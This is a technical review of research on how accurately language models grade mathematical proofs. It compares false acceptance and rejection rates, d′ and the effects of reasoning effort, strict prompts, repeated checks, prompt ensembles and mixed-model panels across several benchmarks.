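where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. So z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(98%) ≈ 2. A grader that judges 84% of both kinds of proof correctly has a d′ of about 2. A much more lenient grader that passes 98% of correct proofs and fails only half of the flawed ones has the same d′, and it could match the 84% grader just by lowering its threshold.

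The table applies this to the VerifierBench results. The second column gives each model's score for writing undergraduate-level proofs, which Kong and colleagues measured separately.

| Grader | Proof-writing score | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh setting) | 64.5 | 26.7% | 21.1% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 29.4% | 21.9% | 1.3 |
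| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5 | 51.0% | 6.0% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 44.8% | 8.5% | 1.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 61.3% | 4.8% | 1.4 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that stronger general reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to better verification, and the d′ values support this. GPT-5.5 was far better than Intern-S2-Preview-35B at writing proofs and, as a grader, passed fewer than half as many flawed ones. But the two have the same d′, which measures how well a grader separates correct proofs from flawed ones, so their grading differs mostly in strictness. Claude Opus 4.8 was second best at writing proofs but passed the largest share of flawed ones.

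GPT-5.2 is the exception. GPT-5.5, a later model from the same developer, made fewer errors of both kinds, so it was better at grading. The other differences in d′ could easily be chance, since the margins of error are about ±0.2.

The calculation assumes that suspicion follows bell curves, and we can't test that assumption with only one pass/fail threshold per grader. VerifierBench consists of hard cases, which may hide differences that would appear on ordinary proofs. Its results are from July 2026 and may not hold for models released since.

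Stronger models were better at the step-by-step judgements that Pandit and colleagues collected in 2025. Calculated from the rates given earlier, d′ was 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, 1.5 for Seed-OSS-36B, 2.0 for o3 and 2.4 for GPT-5. On QEDBench, d′ was about 1.3 for Llama 4 Maverick and 1.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick's false acceptance rate was twice as high, mostly because it was less strict.

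The choice of proofs can matter more than the choice of grader. Naik and colleagues report a false acceptance rate of 5% for GPT-5.2 at high effort on IMO-GradingBench, compared with 35.0% for GPT-5.2 on VerifierBench. There may be a misprint, because they describe 14% as "well below" the 5% rate in the same sentence. The two sets differ in mathematical level, in how researchers selected the proofs and in what counts as a flaw.

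### Cheap graders with a reference solution

Grayzel asked whether a cheap open model could replace a frontier one if it had help. Each grader saw a reference solution and a general scoring guide, but not the marking scheme for each problem. The main test used 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 57 of which human graders had passed with 6 or 7 points. Every model ran at its strongest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also ran at its default.

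The published figures are the share of verdicts that matched the human verdict and an F1 score, which equals 2T/(2T + E) for a grader that correctly passes T proofs and makes E errors. We can calculate from these how often a grader fails correct proofs and how often it passes flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, made 29 errors and had an F1 score of 0.785, so T = 53. It therefore failed 4 of the 57 correct proofs and passed 25 flawed ones.

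| Grader | Verdicts matching people | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 14% | 9% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 11% | 21% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 17% | 7% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default effort | 84.0% | 20% | 5% | $7.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 84.0% | 18% | 11% | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 25% | 9% | $0.71 |

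In the best of its four runs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human graders slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did, at about a hundredth of the price. Its average across the four runs was 85.1%, close to the 85.5% that Claude Opus 4.7 scored in its only run. Grayzel set a 5-point margin in advance for calling a cheap grader "no worse" than a frontier one, and both GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash met it.

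No single cheap model was reliably best. DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook GPT-OSS-120B on the full set of 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, and the order of the three cheap models reversed on ProofBench, with Gemma-4-31B first. They differed mainly in strictness. On the full IMO-GradingBench set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed about 10% of the flawed proofs, GPT-OSS-120B 18% and Gemma-4-31B 28%, but all three were similarly good at telling correct proofs from flawed ones (d′ between 2.1 and 2.3).

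Naik and colleagues found that smaller models trailed by up to about 10 points. Grayzel suggests that the reference solution closed the gap by doing work the grader would otherwise have to do. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in reasoning effort. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 72% of an earlier sample at minimal effort and 84% at its highest setting. Either the reference solution or the extra reasoning could have removed much of the gap, and no test varied them separately. The studies also use different pass marks.

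A reference solution can help only a grader that can use it. On the doctored olympiad solutions of Ospanov and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed with the experts less with a reference solution and marking scheme than with neither. The researchers found that such small models often made things up instead of following the reference.

The one advantage the frontier models kept in Grayzel's test was ranking proofs closer to the human order, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.72 against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap models. The small sample may explain this difference, since the cheap models reached 0.70 to 0.74 on the full benchmark, where Grayzel did not run the frontier models.

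### Switching reasoning on

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on their 48 olympiad solutions and used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement. This version of Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so one difference of 4 points counts as much as sixteen differences of 1 point.

The two experts reached a kappa of 0.76, and no model matched them. With a reference solution and marking scheme, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best average for a single attempt, 0.63. Without these aids, no model exceeded 0.53.

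DeepSeek-V4-Flash can grade with or without a reasoning phase, so we can compare the two directly. The last column shows how far its average score was above or below the human average, in points out of 7.

| Aids | Reasoning | Agreement with people | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and marking scheme | off | 0.23 | +2.06 |
| Reference and marking scheme | on | 0.63 | −0.62 |
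| None | off | 0.07 | −2.51 |
| None | on | 0.40 | −1.41 |

Reasoning greatly improved agreement both with and without the aids. It turned a very lenient grader into a slightly harsh one when the aids were provided, but made an overly harsh grader less harsh when they were not, so the improvement was more than a general shift towards strictness.

The harshness without aids is surprising because o3 and the other graders on ProofBench scored too high without them. The mix of grades may explain the difference. Only 94 of ProofBench's 435 proofs earned 6 points or more, which leaves a lot of room to score too high. Ospanov and colleagues chose the target grades for their solutions at random, so a grader could easily err in either direction. A model without a marking scheme may also have treated a planted error as ruining a solution that people still gave partial credit.

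Switching on reasoning helped some models more than others. With aids, kappa differed between the two modes by 0.32 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but by only 0.07 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-5 reached 0.56 with aids, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o, and over-scored by 1.0 points on average, compared with 3.1 for GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.57, while the newer and larger Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.47. With only 48 solutions to six problems, a gap of 0.1 could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is too large for that.

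### More effort from the same model

Extra effort made little difference to graders that already reasoned a lot. In Grayzel's test, moving Gemini 3.1 Pro from default to high effort raised its average reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens (word fragments) and quadrupled the cost. Ten of its 200 verdicts changed, but it agreed with people exactly as often as before, because it passed 26 flawed proofs instead of 29 and failed 6 correct ones instead of 3. If this is more than noise, the extra reasoning made Gemini stricter but no more accurate.

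GPT-5.5's grading on VerifierBench changed even less with longer reasoning. It rejected 73.8% of flawed proofs and accepted 78.4% of correct ones at the "high" setting, against 73.3% and 78.9% at "xhigh". The score that also takes the grader's reasons into account rose only from 63.6 to 64.9. The same increase in effort raised GPT-5.5's score for *writing* undergraduate proofs much more, from 53.3 to 64.5.

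GPT-OSS-120B gained 12 points, but it started from a much lower level of reasoning effort, going from minimal to the highest setting. A reasonable guess is that a grader needs enough reasoning to work through the proof once and gains little from more. These results can't confirm that, because they come from different models and none of the three was tested across the full range of effort.

Naik and colleagues plot the effect of reasoning effort on accuracy but give no numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort had the highest balanced accuracy, though high effort helped the open models. The frontier models' averages include results from the prompt that made graders reject correct proofs. If longer reasoning gives graders more chances to find fault under that prompt, the averages could hide a benefit under the other two prompts.

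The clearest benefit of effort was in self-consistency, which improved for all six models. The most consistent open model was still 7.6 points behind the least consistent frontier one. But a consistent grader can still be wrong. If a grader passes a certain flawed proof with probability p each time, three independent verdicts match with probability

p³ + (1 − p)³.

If a grader passes a flawed proof with probability p, three independent gradings all agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. This is about 44% when p = 25% and about 86% when p = 5%. It is also about 86% when p = 95%, even though the grader is then almost always wrong. Higher consistency makes a verdict easier to reproduce, but only a comparison with human labels shows whether the grader has become more accurate.

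### Solving problems and grading proofs

A model that can solve a problem ought to be better at grading others' solutions to it. Kong and colleagues tested this on 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both their proof-writing and proof-grading benchmarks. They ranked 11 entries (ten models, with GPT-5.5 at two settings) twice, once by how well they wrote proofs and once by how well they graded 91 proofs of the same problems. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

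Skill at writing proofs correlated strongly with rejecting flawed proofs for good reasons (0.784), negatively with accepting correct ones (−0.492), and only weakly with the score that combines the two (0.214). With 11 entries, a correlation weaker than about 0.62 could plausibly arise by chance, so only the first result is reliable. Better provers appear to demand more of a proof, so they catch more flaws but may also reject some correct proofs. GPT-5.5 wrote the best proofs, but GLM-5.2, which ranked seventh at writing, had the highest combined grading score.

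*Judging What We Cannot Solve* compares problems instead of models. The gap between a grader's average scores for correct and wrong solutions shrank sharply on problems the grader itself rarely solved, although it didn't disappear. A stronger model solves more problems, so it should grade well on more of them. But solutions to hard problems may also contain subtler mistakes, which would reduce the gap even for a grader that knew the solution.

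Kong and colleagues also note that GPT-5.5 made few reasoning and structural errors in its own proofs but often overlooked such errors when grading. They conclude that avoiding a mistake doesn't guarantee detecting it. This is plausible, but the first count comes from GPT-5.5's own 94 failed proofs and the second from its grading of other models' proofs, where such errors may have been more common or harder to see.

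A model trained specifically to grade may outperform a more capable general model. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on roughly 2,000 expert-annotated proofs and 1,200 repaired ones, rewarding it for the quality of its reasons as well as its verdicts. On 94 held-out proofs, the trained model accepted 81.4% of the correct proofs and rejected 77.0% of the flawed ones in a single pass. The untrained version scored 76.1% and 51.6%, and GPT-5.5 scored 63.2% and 80.0%. Training raised the small model's d′ from about 0.8 to 1.6, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The sample is small, and the training set may have included other proofs of the same problems, but the result is consistent with that of the 8-billion-parameter grader from the Open Proof Corpus, which came close to much larger models after training on human labels.

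### Effects on each type of error

Kong and colleagues provide the best evidence on which flaws a stronger grader catches. For each type of error, they counted the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 and Intern-S2-Preview-35B passed. These counts don't give miss rates, but both graders marked the same proofs, so the ratio of their misses equals the ratio of their miss rates.

| Error in the passed proof | Intern-S2-Preview-35B | GPT-5.5 | Reduction |
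|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy: wrong goal or misread problem | 34 | 11 | 68% |
| Assumption: unsupported premise or misapplied theorem | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| Reasoning: unjustified leap, circular argument, false claim or miscalculation | 152 | 74 | 51% |
| Structure: incomplete argument or wrong reference to an earlier step | 59 | 25 | 58% |
| Other | 1 | 1 | none |
| All | 251 | 112 | 55% |

Missed reasoning errors fell by the smallest percentage among the four named types and made up two thirds of the errors GPT-5.5 still missed. The differences between types are too small to support a firm conclusion, though. If every type had fallen by the overall 55%, GPT-5.5 would have missed about 15 strategy errors, 2 assumption errors, 68 reasoning errors and 26 structural errors, which is close to the actual counts. GPT-5.5 also marked many more correct proofs as wrong than the smaller model did, so at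 least part of the reduction comes from stricter grading, as the equal d′ values suggest.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* also suggests that graders have a persistent weakness in catching missing steps. The researchers examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above its own average, even after grading each one 64 times, and that another method had marked down. Of these, 80 left out intermediate steps that a reader would need. The researchers chose cases where the two methods disagreed, so 80 out of 112 isn't the rate at which the grader misses such gaps.

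None of these studies reports one grader's miss rates by error type at two levels of reasoning effort. Kong and colleagues already have GPT-5.5's verdicts at two settings and could make that comparison by sorting the second set by error type. Ospanov and colleagues could do the same for their planted errors, with and without reasoning, although these include only 27 logical gaps and 18 misapplied theorems.

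The table below brings the evidence together by type of error. An empty cell means that none of these studies measured the effect.

| Error | Effect of a stronger model | Effect of more reasoning | How direct the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing flawed proofs | Less frequent on olympiad proofs, by 13.3 points on average; on VerifierBench, mostly a difference in strictness | Little change for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already reasoned at length | Direct |
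| Failing correct proofs | Almost no difference on olympiad proofs; more frequent for GPT-5.5 than for a small open model | Little change for GPT-5.5; 3 of 57 became 6 of 57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct, but the Gemini counts are small |
| Scores that are too high on average | GPT-4o over-scored by 3.1 points and GPT-5 by 1.0, both with aids | DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 2.1 points too high to 0.6 too low, with aids | Direct, from 48 solutions |
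| Accepting unjustified steps | GPT-5.5 missed about half as many reasoning errors as a small open model | | Partial, because reasoning errors also include false claims and miscalculations |
| Overlooking omitted cases | GPT-5.5 missed 58% fewer structural errors | | Indirect, because structural errors include other kinds of incompleteness |
| Overlooking circular arguments | | | None, because the counts include them among reasoning errors |
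| Overlooking missing hypotheses | GPT-5.5 missed one assumption error and a small open model five | | Very weak, from six misses |
| Credit for polished presentation | Scores rose slightly with formula density for Llama 4 Maverick but not for GPT-5.2 Pro | | Indirect, from a correlation that ignores proof quality |
| Credit for resembling a known solution | | | None |
| Self-preference and family preference | | | None |
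| Changing verdicts on the same proof | Less frequent for both frontier models than for any of the four open ones | Less frequent for all six models | Direct |

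## What strict instructions, repeated checks and mixed panels change

People who can't get a stronger grader can still change their current grader's instructions, run it several times or combine it with other models. As with stronger models, a lower false acceptance rate may only mean that the grader has become stricter, so the false rejection rate matters just as much.

### Stricter instructions

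Naik and colleagues compared three prompts. The strictest, called GIMO, makes the grader evaluate a proof step by step. With it, most models passed almost no flawed proofs, but they also failed many correct ones. The balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort dropped by 27.3 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs passed and the share of flawed proofs failed. So unless GPT-5.2 passed more flawed proofs with GIMO, the share of correct proofs it failed must have risen by at least twice that drop, or about 55 points, to more than half.

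Naik and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reading causes false rejections, because a later part of a proof can resolve an apparent problem in an earlier one. Kong and colleagues describe two other sources of false rejections. Some graders penalise conventional omissions, such as not rederiving a standard linear approximation used in a stability argument. Others insist on one of several equivalent definitions. In one example, the grader expects open intervals to generate the Borel sets (the standard family of measurable sets of real numbers) and fails a proof that uses closed intervals, although both generate the same family. Demanding more rigour would probably make graders penalise more conventional omissions, and it wouldn't help them recognise that two definitions are equivalent.

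Strict instructions also don't reveal every flaw. Extreme Skeptic, the strictest of the twelve error-finding prompts from Naik and colleagues, tells the grader to presume that a proof is incorrect and to "accept nothing on faith". With this prompt, GPT-OSS-120B identified the right error in only 108 of the 140 flawed proofs. With False Lemma Verifier, the grader checks only whether a simple counterexample refutes any lemma the proof states. The grader rarely failed a correct proof this way but missed many errors. The results also differed from those of the Strict Grader prompt on 51% of the problems, so the wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model.

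Gonzalez and colleagues tried another kind of strictness, a course-specific marking scheme that penalises advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.69 under the experts' scheme and 0.67 under the course scheme, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the model's own standard of correctness overrides specific penalties, and that more detailed instructions bring diminishing returns.

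The test can't support a conclusion that strong. The experts never scored under the course scheme, so a grader that partly followed it would also show a slightly lower correlation with their scores. The correlation also wouldn't change if a grader took the same amount off every proof. Scores did fall a little under the course scheme, from an average of 0.957 to 0.926 for proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 0.883 to 0.866 for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy under GIMO shows that instructions can change verdicts greatly. But neither study found a single stricter instruction that made a grader better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones.

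### Twelve votes with varied instructions

The twelve error-finding prompts together led GPT-OSS-120B to 137 of the 140 annotated errors. They also work on other models, but not equally well. GPT-OSS-20B reported errors in 137 of the proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90, and about 85% of each model's reported errors matched the annotated one.

These figures count a flaw as found if any of the twelve prompts reveals it, which would be a bad rule for grading. If each prompt independently failed 10% of correct proofs, a correct proof would pass all twelve only 0.9¹² = 28% of the time. Naik and colleagues therefore ran another automated search, this time for prompts and a voting rule that would maximise balanced accuracy.

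The resulting *ensemble*, a set of gradings combined into one verdict, makes twelve calls to the same model. Five use a general grading prompt. The other seven each use a specialised prompt, for example to check the conditions of every cited theorem or to compare what the proof establishes with what the problem asked. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight calls pass it.

The prompt ensemble raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and self-consistency by up to 15.9 points across the four open models. (The figures for Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench, 75.5% before and 85.2% after, give a slightly larger gain of 9.7 points.) The search used only GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, so the gains for the other three models are good evidence that the prompts address weaknesses the models share. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble passed 14% of flawed proofs and failed 14% of correct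 ones. Naik and colleagues report that both error rates fell, which a stricter threshold alone can't achieve.

The voting rule limits what the specialised prompts can contribute. If all five general calls pass a proof, at least five of the seven specialised calls must reject it before the ensemble does. When only the theorem-checking prompt detects a misapplied theorem, the other eleven calls outvote it. The ensemble therefore misses some of the rare errors that a single prompt can find, but it also makes fewer false rejections.

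Naik and colleagues also tested whether varying the prompts matters. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt gave about the same results as an ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt twelve times did worse than the varied ensemble on both measures, even though they chose the voting threshold for the repeated prompt after seeing the results.

Repeating one prompt can also leave verdicts unstable. Suppose a proof needs eight favourable votes from twelve calls to pass, and the grader favours it two times out of three. It then gets eight votes on average and passes about 63% of the time, so the verdict is no more predictable than one from a single call.

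### Repeating the same check

A majority vote corrects only the mistakes that a grader makes on some attempts and not on others. On the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues compared single verdicts with the majority of five verdicts for 13 graders. Eleven improved, by 0.6 to 4.4 points. GPT-5 went from 89.3% to 90.8%, about four more correct verdicts on 292 proofs. If its five verdicts had been independent, the majority would have been right 99% of the time. Errors in the human labels can't explain the whole shortfall, since a perfect grader would still score about 95% if the judges mislabel 5% of proofs.

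In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, GPT-5 graded 48 proofs that GPT-OSS had written for the two hardest problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. If it had made independent mistakes at that rate, a majority vote over five gradings of each proof would have passed about one. The researchers report that neither majority voting nor a reference solution helped, so GPT-5 probably made the same mistakes each time.

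*Pessimistic verification* fails a proof if any of several checks finds an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue for this rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* on the grounds that a single check is unlikely to find an error. Majority voting, by contrast, discards an error that only one check in five finds.

Suppose a grader accepts 40% of flawed proofs and rejects 5% of correct ones. If its verdicts are independent, three checks will all accept a flawed proof with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%, and at least one will reject a correct proof with probability 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. Requiring all three to accept would therefore greatly reduce false acceptances but moderately increase false rejections.

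But some flaws are much harder to see than others. Suppose that one flawed proof in five always fools the grader. The grader must then pass 25% of the rest, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. After three passes,

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ ≈ 21%

of flawed proofs still get through. The table shows what happens with more passes.

| Passes | False acceptance, independent verdicts | False acceptance, one flawed proof in five always passes | False rejection | Balanced accuracy, independent | Balanced accuracy, one in five |
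|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 9.8% | 87.1% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% | 14.3% | 89.7% | 82.2% |
| 12 | under 0.1% | 20% | 46% | 77.0% | 67.0% |

When the grader never catches certain flaws, it does best with two passes. After that, almost every new objection is to a correct proof. The table assumes that false rejections are independent. Their number would grow more slowly if the grader kept objecting to the same correct proofs.

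Huang and colleagues also reduce the waste by having later passes check smaller pieces. In their *progressive* version, the grader checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. With three rounds, it makes at most seven checks. With GPT-5-mini on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%. The published scores imply that false acceptance fell from about 34% to 18%.

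Most of that improvement comes from strictness. The d′ measure from the previous section, which separates a grader's skill from its strictness, rises only from about 1.8 to 1.9. Huang and colleagues summarise performance with the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which rose from 0.768 to 0.833. This mean also rises when a lenient grader balances its errors. A grader with the original d′ could have reached about 0.82 just by lowering its threshold until both error rates were equal. That accounts for roughly three quarters of the gain.

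### When the labels are wrong

Huang and colleagues believe that the benchmark understates their method, because many of the apparent false rejections are right. They read a selection of the proofs that human graders had given full marks and the progressive method had rejected, and sorted the objections into three groups:

| Grader | Critical error that the label had missed | Minor or easily fixed error | Unwarranted objection |
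|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

In 10 of 20 objections, GPT-5-mini identified a critical error. If half of all its rejections of supposedly correct proofs were justified, its false rejection rate would be about 8% instead of 15%, and more of the gain would come from detecting errors. This is plausible, since human judges tend to overlook errors.

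However, the review covers only 10 or 20 proofs per grader, and the people who proposed the method apparently did the classifying while seeing the grader's objection. They count a skipped step that is hard to fill as critical, which other experts might dispute. They also examined only proofs that the grader had rejected, so they couldn't find flawed proofs that both the human grader and the model had passed. Counting those would raise the false acceptance rate. A fair correction would send a random sample of all the proofs to new experts who didn't know the model's verdicts.

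Qwen3-30B, a weak grader, made unwarranted criticisms in 18 of 20 cases, so running it more often would mostly add false alarms.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the method helps a model write better proofs, in a loop where Gemini 3 Pro revised its solution until the checks found no error. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with twelve repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the progressive method. The progressive loop used nearly eight times as many tokens as answering once, but fewer than the loop with twelve whole-proof checks. The totals come from only six problems, and the score on one of them fell from 6 to 4 under both loops, so another run could easily change which method scores higher.

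### Writing out every step

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (June 2026) describes a checker that splits a proof into steps and tries to write a more detailed derivation of each one, which must reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning. The checker records whether each statement in the derivation comes from the proof, outside literature or routine rules. Any outside result needs a proof or a precise source.

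Each step starts as open. It becomes verified when the checker completes the derivation, or flawed when the checker points to a specific error and confirms it on a second check. The checker accepts the proof only if every step is verified, and it stops after five rounds without progress.

Like the Proof Repair prompt, this approach uses graders' habit of filling gaps by making them write down the missing reasoning, so that someone can compare it with the proof. But the checker tests whether a gap can be filled, not whether the author filled it, so a good score may partly reflect a more forgiving standard.

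The checker made three errors on the 21 research-level test proofs, all of them rejections of valid proofs. In one case, the problem required a matrix only to be positive semidefinite, which allows zeros on the diagonal. The proof divided by the diagonal entries because specialists in that area assume they are positive.

The comparison methods show how little the sample can settle:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Correct in total (of 21) |
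|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Checker's model, whole proof at once | 7.3 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| Checker's model, sentence by sentence | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Full step-level checker | 8.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |

The figures are averages over three trials. Sentence-by-sentence reading, without the detailed records, did as well overall as the full checker. The full checker caught one more invalid proof but also rejected one more valid proof, which could be due to a small difference in strictness or to chance. Even with no misses in ten invalid proofs, the underlying false acceptance rate could be as high as about 31%.

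Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when a single plain prompt asked it to find any flaws or non-trivial gaps. The researcher suspects that Gemini had learned from online discussions of these problems, which come from a public challenge. It may also just be a better grader. Either way, a perfect score from one prompt means this set of proofs can't show that step-level checking is necessary.

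### Comparing proofs instead of judging them

When a model has written several proofs of one problem, the grader can choose the best without deciding whether any is correct. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini choose among eight of its own proofs. Comparing them in pairs raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to as much as 47%, while picking by verdict or score gave 36%. These figures come from 60 problems for which people had labelled all eight proofs.

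Leniency explains why verdicts help so little here. If two of the eight proofs are correct, and the grader passes 95% of correct proofs and 40% of flawed ones, it will pass on average 1.9 correct proofs and 2.4 flawed ones. A proof picked at random from those that pass will then be correct only about 44% of the time. Pass/fail verdicts can't separate the proofs that pass, but a direct comparison still can. A general tendency to score too high also matters less in a comparison, because it applies to both proofs.

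A knockout tournament among eight proofs needs seven comparisons, about as many calls as giving eight verdicts. The other pairwise method compares proofs over many rounds and computes a rating for each, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of proofs. It did only about 3 points better than the tournament. Choosing by verdict or score stopped improving after about five proofs, but both comparison methods continued to improve. On the larger set of 134 problems, the rating method increased the share of correct proofs by 17 points.

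Ranking can't replace verification because it always picks a winner, even when all eight proofs are flawed. Only 47% of the chosen proofs were correct. A sensible procedure would rank the proofs and then check the winner.

A grader's choice between two proofs can also depend on which one it reads first. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had older open models from four families compare answers to general questions, showing each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Proofs leave less room for taste, and stronger models may be more consistent, but the test is easy to repeat, and any tournament between proofs should show each pair in both orders.

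### Mixing model families

If one grader keeps missing the same flaws, a grader from another developer might catch them. How much this helps depends on how often the two err on the same proofs. For a panel of k graders, the number of independent votes to which the panel is equivalent is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two graders' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same items.

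Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority opinion of 100 people as the label. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On all three datasets, the best single model did at least as well as the whole panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

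In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models choosing between pairs of answers provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. Their errors still overlapped when the model family, prompt style or training seed changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts by the same Qwen3 model, so five verdicts provide barely more evidence than one. Combining models from different families didn't make the verdicts independent when all the models received the same prompt.

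None of these tasks involved proofs, but the correlations show what a panel might achieve. Suppose two graders each pass 40% of flawed proofs and fail 5% of correct ones, and a proof must satisfy both. Together they pass a flawed proof with probability

0.4² + r × 0.4 × 0.6.

If the two graders' errors were independent, the pair would pass 16% of flawed proofs. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between models, it would pass about 25%, and with 0.95, as for repeated verdicts by one model, about 39%. At 0.39, the pair would also fail about 8% of correct proofs. It would be more accurate than a single grader, but the gain would be much smaller than with independent errors.

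There is little direct evidence on proofs. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, reports more false acceptances when the same model wrote and checked a proof, even in separate calls. This is an observation from development, and the paper gives no counts.

In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) describe a system that worked on the open problem of finding the largest share of a two-way binary conversation that an adversary can erase while the receiver still recovers the message. Mathematicians know only that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each claimed solution, and all three had to approve it.

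Twelve attempts reached the panel. Gemini approved three that claimed the answer was 2/3, and GPT rejected all twelve. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system with Gemini as its only checker would have announced a solution three times, and that using different models prevented this. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main author in the run that produced ten of the twelve attempts, so it may have approved the three because graders have difficulty finding their own mistakes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of adding a second check or of not letting a model grade its own work. No expert examined the three disputed proofs. The panel also saw no proof known to be correct, so the results don't show how often it would reject one.

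Claude gave no usable verdict in ten of the twelve cases, because its calls failed or the system could not read its output. The system recorded each failure as a rejection, which made unanimous approval impossible and left failures indistinguishable from mathematical objections. Xu and colleagues say that any rule requiring more than one approval would have stopped the three proofs. This is true of the recorded votes, but Claude gave only two usable verdicts, so its vote was missing for at least one of the three proofs. Its approval would have given that proof a majority.

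QEDBench has most of the data needed to measure how much a second developer's model adds, since graders from seven developers scored the same expert-marked proofs. For each pair of graders, one could count the flawed proofs that both passed and compare that with the number their separate error rates would predict if their errors were independent.
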